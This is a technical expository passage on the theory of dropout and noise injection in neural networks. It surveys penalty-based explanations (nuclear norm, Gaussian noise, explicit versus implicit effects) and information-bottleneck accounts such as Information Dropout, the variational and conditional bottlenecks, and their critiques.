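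Linear networks show where this leads. In a network with no nonlinearity, hidden unit j has a vector of incoming weights vⱼ and a vector of outgoing weights uⱼ, and the whole network multiplies its input by a single matrix M. If the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, the average penalty per example is δ/(1−δ) · Σⱼ ‖uⱼ‖²‖vⱼ‖². Many different settings of the two layers produce the same M, and training is free to choose the cheapest. With r hidden units (at least as many as the rank of M), the lowest possible value is

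δ/(1−δ) · ‖M‖∗²/r,

where ‖M‖∗ is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. These are the factors by which M stretches its inputs along its main directions. The minimum requires every hidden unit to carry an equal share.

Penalising the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values, favours matrices that act along few directions. Singular values of (2, 0) and (√2, √2) have the same sum of squares, but their squared nuclear norms are 4 and 8. Dropout therefore favours low-rank solutions. It also spreads them evenly over the units. Li and colleagues trace this result from Cavazza and coauthors' work on matrix factorisation to linear networks, deep linear networks and shallow ReLU networks.

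Dividing by r weakens the penalty in wider layers. Doubling the number of hidden units halves the minimum penalty for computing the same function.

### Gaussian noise in every layer

With noise in several layers of a nonlinear network, an exact formula is out of reach. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, added Gaussian noise to the input and every hidden layer, then expanded the loss. The main term of the penalty for one example is

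½ Σₖ σₖ² Tr(JₖᵀHJₖ).

Here σₖ² is the noise variance in layer k, Jₖ holds the slopes of the outputs with respect to that layer's activations, H holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, and Tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. For squared loss, the penalty is Bishop's slope penalty applied at every layer. For cross-entropy, H contains the factors p(1−p) from logistic regression, so the penalty weights slopes most heavily where the network is uncertain.

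A wave sin(ωx) has a slope proportional to ω, so a penalty on squared slopes grows with the square of the frequency. Camuto and colleagues conclude that the noise favours functions without rapid oscillations, especially in the layers near the output. The last layer's weights affect the slope of the output with respect to every noisy layer, whereas the first layer's weights affect only the slope with respect to the input.

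Experiments compared the main term with everything the expansion leaves out. In six-layer networks with 256 units per layer and noise variances from 0.1 to 4, the main term was larger for all 250 random initialisations, on both photographs and house prices. It stayed larger over the first 100 training steps. When networks were trained on photographs of house numbers with the formula in place of noise of variance 0.1, their test loss changed over training much as it did with the noise. This is good evidence that the formula approximates the effect of moderate additive noise in networks with smooth activation functions. But the direct comparison of the terms covers only the start of training, and a network can reduce a penalty from additive noise by enlarging its activations.

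### Separating the penalty from the random updates

The penalty describes how dropout changes the loss averaged over random masks, but training never computes this average. Each update uses one random mask per example, so its gradient fluctuates around the gradient of the average loss. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, call the change in the average loss the explicit effect and the influence of the fluctuations the implicit effect.

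To separate the effect of the penalty from that of the noise in the updates, researchers drew k dropout masks for each example and averaged the k gradients before updating the weights. The average loss is the same for every k, but the variance of the dropout noise in the updates falls to 1/k of its value with one mask. If only the penalty mattered, k should not affect the final result.

The experiments used LSTM networks, which read text one word at a time, trained on two small collections of text. Performance was measured by perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per word. A perplexity of 70 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing between 70 equally likely words, so lower is better. Perplexity on held-out text rose sharply as k grew. But even with k = 32, the networks overfitted less than without dropout, so the penalty also helped.

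Averaging the gradients could have hurt performance for some reason other than the lost noise, so Wei and colleagues added noise back. They took the difference between the gradients under two fresh masks, which has mean zero, and scaled it to restore the variance that averaging had removed. With k = 4, this recovered the performance of ordinary dropout.

They then replaced both effects with formulas. For the explicit effect, they used a penalty like that of Camuto and colleagues, but with the noise variance of each unit proportional to its squared activation, as in dropout. They left out the curvature of the network itself, which can make the penalty negative. For the implicit effect, they added random noise to the updates, with a variance computed from the slopes of the loss. On the Penn Treebank, a collection of about 890,000 words and symbols, the best results on held-out text were:

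| Training method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No dropout | about 120 |
| Tuned ridge penalty | 112.04 |
| Analytic penalty alone | 84.52 |
| Ordinary dropout | 73.76 |
| Analytic penalty and update noise | 72.99 |

The penalty alone accounts for roughly three quarters of dropout's improvement. Matching dropout also required random noise, so a fixed penalty did not completely replace dropout here. Using the formulas made training about three times slower.

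The factor H was essential. When Wei and colleagues replaced it with equal weights for all outputs, perplexity rose to 108.76, little better than with a ridge penalty. The p(1−p) weighting that Wager and colleagues found in logistic regression therefore also matters in a deep network.

The implicit effect disappeared with more data. On WikiText-103, a collection of 103 million words and symbols, a transformer (the architecture behind most current language models) had a perplexity of 29.45 without regularisation and 23.39 with dropout. Averaging over four masks gave 23.14, so reducing the noise did no harm. The analytic penalty alone lowered perplexity to 24.12, achieving 88% of dropout's improvement. With only a fifth of the data, averaging over four masks slightly worsened perplexity, from 46.05 to 47.40.

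### Where the expansion fails

The second-order formula worked surprisingly well, given that the LSTM experiments used δ = 0.4. At δ = 0.5, dropout either removes an activation or doubles it, so the disturbance is as large as the activation. Disturbances this large cause no error in the formulas for squared loss, which are exact. In other cases, the expansion uses only the slope and curvature at the noise-free point, so it can be inaccurate when the masks move the network far from that point.

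The four-unit example from the first section shows how much the second-order penalty can differ from the exact one. The weighted sum is 3 without noise and has a variance of 33 over the 16 masks. With a logistic output, the second-order penalty is ½ × 0.045 × 33 ≈ 0.75, while the exact penalty, averaged over the masks, is 1.19. With a ReLU, squared loss and a target of 3, the expansion overestimates the penalty, giving 33 instead of 20. This is because the ReLU sets negative sums to zero, but the expansion extends the straight line it follows near 3.

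Dropout noise averages out more in larger layers. If n units contribute equally to a sum of 1, the standard deviation of the sum at δ = 0.5 is 1/√n, or 0.5 for four units and 0.05 for 400. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that large dropout probabilities may invalidate the expansion, but argue that expanding around the next layer's values could solve this without changing the final formula. This is plausibly because each of those values averages the noise from many units. Averaging helps less when large positive and negative contributions cancel, as they partly do in the earlier four-unit example.

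Wager and colleagues found the same pattern of errors in logistic regression. Their approximation was generally accurate, but too high for undecided predictions and too low for very confident ones. On a task with 22,000 features, it stayed close to the exact penalty through most of training and became slightly less accurate as the predictions grew confident.

Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025), in *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, found that strong input noise in two-layer networks favoured the part of the gradient that depends on the current errors over the part aligned with the dominant direction in the data. A slope penalty had the opposite effect. This is compatible with Bishop's formula because they penalised slopes with respect to the weights, while the formula concerns slopes with respect to the inputs.

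### Recent attempts to replace or measure the penalty

In *Explicit Dropout*, Agrawal and colleagues trained transformers with fixed penalties instead of random masks. A transformer compares each token's query with the keys of other tokens to decide how much of their values to use, then passes the result through a small feed-forward network. Each of these parts has a separate penalty with its own strength. The results below are averages over five runs for the best version of each type.

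| Task | Random dropout | Fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 10 classes (accuracy, %) | 85.45 | 86.38 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes (accuracy, %) | 59.11 | 56.81 |
| Actions in video, Kinetics features (mean average precision, %) | 64.58 | 64.68 |
| Music genres (accuracy, %) | 85.00 | 85.78 |

Apart from the loss on 100 classes, the differences are small, and the penalties had an additional strength setting to tune. The results are also weak evidence about the penalty view, because the formula is not dropout's own penalty. For a single linear layer, the formula reduces to ½δ² times the squared output. In the earlier example with x = (1, 2), changing the weights to (0.5, −0.25) makes both the output and this penalty zero. Dropout's exact penalty is 0.5, because the masks produce outputs of 0, 1, −1 and 0.

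Agrawal and colleagues also tried Arora and coauthors' formula, which is exact for one hidden layer with squared loss. Applied to the feed-forward part, it did well on 10 classes, with 86.02% accuracy, but reached only 55.42% on 100 classes. Applied to queries, keys or values, it cut accuracy on 10 classes to between 47% and 61%.

In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to infer the penalty from trained networks. If training has minimised the loss plus some penalty, the slopes of the two must cancel at the final weights. The penalty's slope is therefore the slope of the ordinary loss, computed without noise, with its sign reversed. The method recovered known penalties fairly accurately, except when they were very weak or very strong.

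Rudoler and colleagues applied this method to dropout networks for handwritten digits, looking for the ridge penalty that best matched the slopes. Even the best match explained only a small part of them, and retraining with that penalty instead of dropout did not recover dropout's test performance. A simple ridge penalty therefore cannot fully account for dropout's effect, in line with Wei and colleagues' results on text. A penalty that depends on the data still might, since Rudoler and colleagues did not fit one to dropout. The fitted ridge penalty was generally smaller in wider networks, which is consistent with the 1/r factor in linear networks.

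### What happens in very wide networks

Chizat, Marion and Yesbay (2025), in *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime*, studied which effects of dropout remain as the width n goes to infinity. Their networks have one hidden layer, a squared loss and an output that averages the units' contributions. Training uses the whole data set at every step, so dropout is the only source of randomness after initialisation. They proved that the limit depends on how the learning rate and the dropout probability change with n, and found five phases.

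With δ and the learning rate fixed, the penalty vanishes because the output averages over so many units that a random mask hardly changes it. Dropout then affects only the updates. At each step, a unit is left unchanged with probability δ, and otherwise takes a step 1/(1−δ) times as large as normal. Computing the gradients for the full network and then discarding a random part of them would have the same effect. Chizat and colleagues argue that this may help the network learn some features by allowing larger steps than would otherwise be stable.

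If the learning rate goes to zero while δ stays fixed, dropout has no effect in the limit. For the penalty to remain, the learning rate must shrink at least as fast as 1/n, and δ must approach 1 fast enough to keep the expected number of active units finite as the network grows. Chizat and colleagues consider such learning rates impractical and point out that adding the penalty directly to the loss would take far less computation.

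Under this theorem, wide networks lose the penalty but keep the random updates. In the WikiText-103 experiment, however, a large transformer kept the benefit of the penalty, and reducing the randomness of its updates did no harm. The results are compatible because the transformer has finite width, many layers and a different loss. Still, the theorem shows that a penalty derived for a small network may not matter in a wide one, and the experiment shows that the two-layer limit poorly predicts the behaviour of at least one large model.

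### Why a lower penalty should help

An exact formula for the penalty does not explain why reducing it lowers the error on new data. Wei and colleagues gave a partial explanation by proving a bound on this error for linear classifiers with cross-entropy loss. The bound is tighter when the first and second derivatives of the loss are small on the training examples, and it can be tight even if the weights are large. The proof does not extend to deep networks.

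The implicit effect has even less theory behind it. According to Li and colleagues, Clara and coauthors proved that dropout's random updates can keep the weights fluctuating indefinitely in linear regression with a fixed learning rate. The proof doesn't show that this noise helps. Wei and colleagues reproduced the implicit effect's benefit on small collections of text by adding noise with the right variance, but they describe why such noise helps as a major open question.

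## The view that noise limits what a layer can carry

A photograph contains far more detail than its label needs, and some of that detail correlates with the training labels by chance. A network that carries all this detail to its last layer can use these chance correlations to fit the training examples. On the information view, noise in a hidden layer destroys some of the detail before later layers can use it, while training preserves the useful part. This would explain why training with noise improves results on new data, which a formula for the penalty alone does not explain.

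### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed the information bottleneck in 1999, well before dropout, as a general way to extract what one variable reveals about another. For a hidden layer, the aim is to find the representation Z that minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y).

The number β sets how many bits about the input one bit about the label is worth. The earlier example of four equally likely images, two of cats and two of dogs, shows how the trade works (all quantities are in bits):

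| Representation | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | Objective at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image's number, no noise | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Image's number, dropout with δ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Animal only, no noise | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For every β above 1, the best representation keeps the animal and nothing else. When β is below 1, the penalty for keeping a bit about the label is larger than the benefit, so the best representation is a constant.

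Some papers put β on I(X;Z) instead. In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) maximise I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z). Their β is the reciprocal of the original one, so a large β means strong compression instead of weak. Achille and Soatto (2016) also put β on I(X;Z) in *Information Dropout*. The descriptions of both papers below keep this convention.

Noise does not help in the table, because the label depends only on the image and a noise-free unit can isolate it. When the input predicts the label unreliably, a noisy representation can score better than every noise-free one. Achille and Soatto point to the case of a single bit. Suppose the label is a fair coin flip and the input is a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. A noise-free representation can only keep the input or discard it, and at β = 1.88 (in the original convention) both options score 0. Flipping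 the input at random 10% of the time leaves 0.53 bits about the input and 0.32 bits about the label, for a slightly better score of −0.07. This improvement gives a mathematical reason for making a layer random.

### Why learning from few examples might require compression

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied the idea to deep networks. Their argument starts from the limited size of the training set. To know what Z reveals about the label, one has to estimate how often each value of Z occurs with each label. If Z has K possible values and there are L labels, that means estimating K × L frequencies from n examples. Shamir, Sabato and Tishby had proved that the resulting estimate of I(Z;Y) is off by at most the order of

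K L/√n.

The number of possible inputs does not appear in this bound, so a layer that sorts images into a few groups allows a reliable estimate even if the images are endlessly varied.

Tishby and Zaslavsky then replaced K with 2^I(X;Z), the effective number of values the layer uses. Each extra bit the layer carries about the input doubles the possible error, and offsetting that takes four times as many examples. Cutting a layer's information from 20 bits to 10 would tighten the bound by the same amount as a millionfold increase in data.

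The data processing inequality implies that a hidden layer can't hold more information about the label than the raw input does. But nearly every photograph in a training set is unique, so its exact pixels give no estimate of how other photographs relate to their labels. Tishby and Zaslavsky concluded that "compression is thus necessary for generalization". They added that approaching the best trade-off between compressing the input and keeping information about the label requires random mappings between layers, which is an argument for noisy layers specifically.

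The argument does not justify the word "necessary". The bound describes the worst case, so the error can be small even when the bound is large. The paper also replaces K with 2^I(X;Z), an approximation it does not prove. Tishby and Zaslavsky ran no experiments and saw no reason to believe that existing training methods would reach the optimum.

### Two phases of training

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby looked for compression in a trained network in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017). They chose a problem small enough for exact counting, with an input of 12 binary digits, which gives 4,096 possible patterns, and a yes-or-no label. The network has seven hidden layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. Each unit applies the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1.

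The layers contain no noise, so if all 4,096 patterns produce different activations, however slightly, I(X;Z) is exactly 12 bits and training cannot change it. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby therefore divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and recorded only the bin of each activation. Two patterns count as the same if their activations fall into the same bin in every unit of the layer. If the patterns were spread evenly over 16 combinations of bins, for example, the layer would carry 4 bits.

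Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked each layer's position in the information plane during training and described two phases. In the short fitting phase, the layers gained information about both the input and the label. In the much longer compression phase, they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the network's ability to generalise to the compression phase.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to noise in the weight updates. Early in training, the slope of the loss is large compared with its variation between batches, so the weights move steadily towards a lower error. Once the training error is small, the variation dominates and the weights move randomly among settings that fit the data, which they call diffusion. They argued that diffusion erases information about the input that is not needed to predict the labels. In the abstract of his talk *The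 Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Neural Networks*, Tishby went further and described deep networks as "provably optimal universal learning machines" for a certain class of problems.

Compression can also do harm. In one of their experiments, which trained on only 5% of the patterns, the second phase removed information about the label too.

The experiment supports the information view of dropout only indirectly, because the noise is in the weight updates. With the weights fixed, the same input pattern always produces the same activations. At most, the result shows that compression accompanies good generalisation, not that noise inside a layer produces it. The two phases are also disputed. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) reports both phases using another estimation method, but critics did not find them in ReLU networks. The plots also show information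 in the binned activations, which is not the same as information in the layer.

### How additive noise caps information

Noise inside a layer limits information more directly. Suppose a unit's noise-free activation has variance S across inputs, and the network adds independent normal noise with variance N. In I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X), the second entropy is just that of the noise, ½ log₂(2πeN). (For continuous quantities, a density takes the place of the probabilities in the definition of entropy.) The noisy activation Z has variance S + N, and no variable with that variance has a higher entropy than a normal one, which has ½ log₂(2πe(S + N)). Subtracting gives

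I(X;Z) ≤ ½ log₂(1 + S/N).

The capacity of a Gaussian channel is ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits, where S is the variance of the signal and N is the variance of the noise. With S = 1 and N = 0.25, a unit carries at most ½ log₂ 5 = 1.16 bits, however precisely the network computed the activation. If the noise is independent across units, the limits add up, so 100 such units carry at most 116 bits. Identifying one of ten equally likely classes takes only log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits.

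The gap between 116 and 3.3 bits leaves plenty of room for superfluous information. Giving each of 60,000 training images its own code takes only 15.9 bits, so a layer with a limit of 116 bits could in principle still identify all of them. To bring the limit on 100 units below 15.9 bits, the noise variance would have to be more than about four times the variance of the activations. To bring it down to 3.3 bits, the noise variance would have to be about 21 times as large as that of the activations.

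Training can raise the limit by enlarging the activations. Doubling them raises S to 4 and the limit per unit from 1.16 to 2.04 bits. The formula does not apply to multiplicative noise, and under some kinds of dropout the information can be infinite.

Vera, Piantanida and Rey Vega (2018), in *The Role of Information Complexity and Randomization in Representation Learning*, prove that I(X;Z) is at most the average divergence between the distributions of Z produced by pairs of inputs. For additive normal noise, the divergence in nats is the squared distance between the two inputs' activations before noise, divided by 2N. With N = 0.25, a pair whose activations are 0.1 apart contributes 0.02 nats, and a pair 2 apart contributes 8. A layer can therefore carry much less information than its capacity if training places the activations close together. The methods below encourage the network to do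 this or to increase the noise.

### A price for information

The obvious approach is to add I(X;Z) to the loss, but it is hard to compute. It can be written as

I(X;Z) = average over inputs x of D(p(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

Here p(z|x) is the distribution of Z for one input x, with the noise included, and p(z) is the distribution of Z over all inputs. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under the first distribution of the logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. p(z|x) is easy to write down because the programmer has chosen the form of the noise. p(z) is a mixture of these distributions over every possible input, which nobody can compute for photographs.

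Alemi and colleagues replace p(z) with a simple distribution r(z), such as a standard normal, and charge the network for D(p(z|x) ‖ r(z)). This charge is never too low on average, because

average of D(p(z|x) ‖ r(z)) = I(X;Z) + D(p(z) ‖ r(z)),

and the last term cannot be negative. The training term is therefore an upper bound on the information, and the excess measures how badly r fits the actual distribution of the representations.

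The unit with S = 1 and N = 0.25 shows how far the penalty exceeds the information the unit carries. A normal noise distribution with mean m and standard deviation s diverges from a standard normal by ½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²) nats. With s² = 0.25 and normally distributed means of variance 1, the average penalty is 0.818 nats, or 1.18 bits, while the unit carries 1.16 bits. Doubling the activations raises the information to 2.04 bits but the penalty to 3.34 bits. The m² term therefore discourages enlarging the activations to overcome the noise.

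The other half of the objective needs a bound too. The usual cross-entropy loss, averaged over the noise, is at least H(Y|Z), so the entropy of the labels minus the loss is a lower bound on I(Z;Y). Adding the two parts gives the training loss

cross-entropy + β × D(p(z|x) ‖ r(z)).

A low penalty proves that the layer carries little information under the noise used in training, but a high penalty may only mean that r fits badly.

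### Information Dropout

Achille and Soatto apply this kind of loss to multiplicative noise. In ordinary dropout, a person chooses one noise level for a whole layer. In Information Dropout, the network learns a noise level for every unit and every input. One training step works as follows:

1. The layer computes its activations f(x) as usual.
2. A second set of weights computes a positive number α(x) for each unit.
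3. The program draws a standard normal number ξ for each unit and computes the multiplier ε = e^(α(x)ξ).
4. The next layer receives z = ε f(x).
5. The program adds β times the divergence of z from a fixed reference distribution to the cross-entropy, and backpropagation updates both sets of weights.

The multiplier ε has a log-normal distribution, meaning its logarithm is normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation α(x). It is always positive, so unlike the multiplier in Gaussian dropout, it never changes an activation's sign. Because ε is a smooth function of α(x), backpropagation can compute how making a unit slightly noisier would change the loss. Less noise usually lowers the cross-entropy but raises the divergence, so training keeps a unit's noise low only if the unit carries enough useful information about the label to outweigh the increase in divergence.

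Achille and Soatto found that very large noise led to poor results, so they kept α below 0.7. At α = 0.7, the multiplier's variance is about 1, the same as in binary dropout with δ = 0.5. Its median is 1 and its mean is 1.28.

The divergence depends on the activation function. For softplus units, which resemble a smoothed ReLU and always give positive activations, Achille and Soatto use a log-normal reference distribution. Taking logarithms turns both distributions into normal ones, with the noisy activation centred on log f(x) and the reference on μ with standard deviation σ. The divergence for one unit is then

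(α(x)² + (log f(x) − μ)²)/(2σ²) − log(α(x)/σ) − ½.

(The paper prints μ² in place of the squared difference, which is correct only if log f(x) = 0.) Take log f(x) = 0, μ = 0 and σ = 1. With α = 0.7, the penalty is 0.245 + 0.357 − 0.5 = 0.10 nats. With α = 0.1, it is 0.005 + 2.303 − 0.5 = 1.81 nats. The penalty for a clear signal is therefore about eighteen times that for a very noisy one. An unusually large activation, with log f(x) = 2, raises each penalty by 2 nats.

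For ReLU units, the reference distribution is uniform on a logarithmic scale, so enlarging the activations does not change the penalty, which is −log α(x) plus a constant. The constant is undetermined because a uniform distribution over an infinite range does not add up to 1. The formula can therefore be used to compare how much information different units carry, but not to calculate a total in bits. A ReLU unit at exactly zero stays at zero whatever the multiplier, and has a separate fixed penalty.

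The reference distribution treats the units as independent, so if two units carry the same information about the input, the penalty counts it twice. Achille and Soatto prove that, with the best reference of this kind, the average penalty equals I(X;Z) plus the total correlation, which measures how far the units depend on one another. Minimising the penalty therefore reduces redundancy between units as well as the information they carry about the input.

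### What Information Dropout removes

The first experiment used images of 96 by 96 pixels, each containing one whole handwritten digit and 21 distractors. Achille and Soatto mapped the divergence at each position in the image to see where information got through. With a small β, the network passed on both the digit and the distractors. With a larger β, the distractors disappeared as soon as a layer's units covered a large enough area to identify them as irrelevant. In the deeper layers, this map was enough to locate the digit. A single noise level for all inputs could not do this, because the digit is in a different place in every image.

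The second experiment measured the loss of irrelevant information. Achille and Soatto covered part of each small photograph with a handwritten digit and trained a network to classify the photograph. They then trained a second network to identify the digit from the first network's noisy representation. As β increased, the second network made more errors on the digit while the first made fewer on the photograph, as the information view predicts. But the second network received the representation with noise added, so the result does not show that the digit had disappeared from the noise-free activations that a network normally uses at test time.

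The third experiment varied the size of the network. On handwritten digits, networks with three hidden layers had lower average error over three runs with Information Dropout than with binary dropout, especially when the networks were small. Information Dropout also beat log-normal noise with the same variance but a constant level, so adapting the noise seems to matter. On small photographs, it did about as well as binary dropout or better. The total information passing through the noisy layers hardly changed with the number of units, because each unit in a smaller network had less noise and carried more information. Binary dropout with a fixed δ cannot make this adjustment, which may be why it hurts small networks.

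When β was too large, however, the error rose steeply because information about the label no longer got through. The values of β are also hard to interpret, since Achille and Soatto divided the divergence by the number of training examples. With 50,000 images, β = 1 in their plots gives a nat of information only 1/50,000 of the weight of a nat of cross-entropy, so small amounts of superfluous information barely raise the loss.

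Dai, Zhu and Wipf (2018), in *Compressing Neural Networks using the Variational Information Bottleneck*, use a related information penalty to make networks smaller. They multiply each unit by normal noise with a learned mean μ and standard deviation σ, and add a penalty of log(1 + μ²/σ²). This has the same form as the capacity formula, with μ² as the signal and σ² as the noise. Training drives the ratio close to zero for many units, which they then remove. In a network for handwritten digits, they kept 97 of 784 pixels, 71 of 300 units in the first hidden layer and 33 of 100 in the second. That left 3.6% of the weights and an error of 1.6%. Other pruning methods with errors of 1.4% to 1.8% kept between 10% and 26% of the weights. The result suggests that the penalty identifies units the task doesn't need, although the penalty is no longer a strict upper bound on information because Dai and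 colleagues dropped a term from the formula.

### The deep variational bottleneck

Alemi and colleagues use additive noise. Their encoder is an ordinary network that takes the input and computes a mean and a standard deviation for each unit of the bottleneck layer. They add normally distributed noise with that standard deviation to each mean, and a softmax layer predicts the label from the result. The reference distribution r(z) is a standard normal.

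Learned noise limits information only because the loss penalises precision. As β approached zero, weakening this penalty, the learned standard deviations shrank towards zero, and the network became almost deterministic and overfitted. In ordinary dropout, δ is fixed, so the network cannot learn to turn the noise off.

On handwritten digits, with 256 bottleneck units, the error was 1.38% without regularisation, 1.34% with dropout and 1.13% with the variational bottleneck. On the usual test set of 10,000 images, that is 21 fewer errors than with dropout. Alemi and colleagues say that establishing the variational bottleneck as the best regulariser would take much more experimentation.

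The error rose sharply above β ≈ 0.01, where the layer carried less than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits and could no longer represent ten classes. It was lowest when the layer carried between 10 and 100 bits, according to the upper bound. That is far more than is needed to specify the label, and most of this range would be enough to identify every training image. If limiting information helped, the best limit was still far from the ideal of keeping only the label.

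In a larger test with photographs from 1,000 classes, Alemi and colleagues trained a small classifier on the 1,536 activations in the second-to-last layer of an existing network.

| Classifier | Information kept (bits, upper bound) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | not computed | 78.75 |
| Learned noise, β = 0 | over 10,000 | 78.87 |
| Learned noise, β = 0.01 | about 45 | 80.12 |

The network could discard almost all of the measured information and still gain more than a percentage point of accuracy. But the existing network that supplied the activations had an accuracy of 80.4%, so the bottleneck only recovered most of what the retrained classifiers had lost. Alemi and colleagues attribute the shortfall to poor settings or too little training. The figure of 10,000 bits may also be far too high, since β = 0 removed the information penalty from the loss.

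### Charging only for superfluous information

The original objective charges for all information about the input, including the part that identifies the label, and then pays the network back for it. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, charges only for the superfluous part and minimises

I(X;Z|Y) − γ I(Z;Y).

Since I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y), this objective is in theory equivalent to the original, with γ = β − 1. Its advantage is that the target for I(X;Z|Y) is always zero, whereas the right value of I(X;Z) depends on the data set. Fischer calls the ideal, where I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), the minimum necessary information. In the cats and dogs example, the ideal representation keeps only the animal.

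Fischer changes the bound by learning a reference distribution b(z|y) for each label, instead of one for all inputs, and penalising D(p(z|x) ‖ b(z|y)). By the same argument as before, the average penalty equals I(X;Z|Y) plus a non-negative term that measures how badly b fits each class. Fischer and Alemi (2020) point out in *CEB Improves Model Robustness* that this bound is tighter than one with a single reference. For example, if the ten classes of a data set form separate clouds, a normal distribution for each class can match them all, which a single normal distribution cannot do.

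Fischer compared 60 networks that classified small pictures of clothing into ten classes. All had the same encoder and a four-unit bottleneck, with no dropout or weight penalty. Networks with a variational or conditional bottleneck were more accurate than the network without noise, and the conditional version was more accurate than the variational one at every strength. At γ = 1, Fischer measured ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats of information in both, exactly the amount needed to specify the label, although the measurement was a lower bound. A stronger bottleneck, with γ = 0.37, was much less accurate.

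Fischer also replaced the labels with random ones, so that the images contained no information about them. The noise-free networks began to memorise the random labels after about 40 passes through the data. Both kinds of bottleneck network with γ from 1 to 148 learned nothing in 100 passes. This is some of the best evidence for the information view, because memorising random labels requires the kind of detail about individual images that the training objective penalises. However, the experiment did not include a comparison with dropout or a weight penalty, so it does not show that only a limit on information has this effect.

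Fischer and Alemi reduced the method to its simplest form. They add normal noise with variance 1 to the second-to-last layer during training and switch it off at test time. The noise level is no longer learned. Each class y has a learned centre c_y, and the reference distribution for the class is a normal with variance 1 around that centre. The divergence between two such normals is half the squared distance between their means, so the charge becomes

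(1/γ) × ½‖f(x) − c_y‖².

On small photographs in ten classes, the networks that trained successfully reached accuracies between 93.9% and 95.1%, compared with 94.4% without noise, so noise helped only slightly at best on ordinary test images. Of 25 networks with different values of γ, those with γ below about 2.7 had only chance accuracy. Fischer and Alemi attribute this to the networks being too small for such a strong bottleneck.

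The formula contains only the distance between an activation and the centre of its class, with no entropy or noise terms. When the noise level is fixed, training lowers the bound on superfluous information by pulling the activations of each class together.

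## The view that compression is really clustering

Sceptics of the information view think there is a reason that Fischer and Alemi's penalty on information reduced to a distance from the class centre. On the clustering view, the information in Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's plots fell as a side effect of training pulling the representations of each class together, and noise is mainly useful for measuring this clustering.

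### Why the information is infinite without noise

If a single noiseless unit has an activation distributed uniformly between −1 and 1, dividing that range into 30 equal bins gives a measured I(X;Z) of log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits. With 300 bins it is 8.2 bits, and with 3,000 it is 11.6. Halving the bin width always adds one bit, so the measurement grows without limit as the bins get narrower. The true information is infinite, because the activation is a real number and every further digit narrows down the input a little more. The figure of 4.9 bits is therefore a result of choosing 30 bins.

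Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved that I(X;Z) is also infinite in deep networks for almost every choice of weights, provided the input's distribution has a continuous part. Their theorem covers smooth activation functions that always increase, such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), and the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero. The plain ReLU is an exception because it can send a whole region of inputs to zero, which can leave the information finite. For the other functions, Amjad and Geiger conclude that a finite estimate reflects the estimator and the data set more than the true information.

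Because real data sets are finite, the information stays constant (at 12 bits for Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's 4,096 patterns, for example) except when two examples start or stop producing identical activations. Its slope with respect to the weights is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot reduce it. Amjad and Geiger therefore credit the good results of bottleneck training to the changes that made it workable, such as added noise, rather than to the bottleneck principle.

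They also object that mutual information ignores how the activations are arranged. In the cats and dogs example, a noise-free unit with the cats at 1 and 2 and the dogs at 3 and 4 carries the same information as one with the cats at 1 and 3 and the dogs at 2 and 4, but a single threshold separates the animals only in the first arrangement. With added noise, the two units no longer carry the same information. Noise blurs neighbouring activations together, and in the second arrangement the neighbours belong to different classes.

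### Compression that depends on the activation function

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's experiment with the original code. The tanh network again gained information about the input and then lost it. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the information rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Both networks did well on test data.

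A single unit shows how weight growth can change the measured information. Let its activation be tanh(wX), where X follows a standard normal distribution, and sort the activations into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. At w = 0.1, the activations occupy only a few bins around zero, giving about 2.6 bits of information. At w = 1, they spread almost evenly over all the bins, giving 4.9 bits. At w = 10, about 87% of them fall into the two outermost bins because tanh is nearly flat for large inputs, and the information drops to about 2 bits. For very large w, it approaches 1 bit, which is just enough to record the sign of the input. Weights usually start small and grow during training, so the measured information rises and then falls. A ReLU unit's activation has no upper limit, so although half of the inputs give zero, the other half spread over more and more bins as w grows.

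The result also depends on where the bins go. Saxe and colleagues spaced the bins evenly in the weighted sum before the tanh, which makes them very narrow in terms of the tanh's output where the function flattens. With these bins, most layers of the same tanh network did not compress. With bins as fine as the computer's precision, the information stayed at 12 bits in most layers. It fell only in the last and smallest layers near the end of training, when the activations came so close to −1 or 1 that the differences between them were too small for the computer to represent.

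Saxe and colleagues also found that compression did not track generalisation. A tanh network trained on 30% of the patterns kept compressing while it overfitted. Neither of two linear networks showed compression, but one generalised well and the other overfitted badly.

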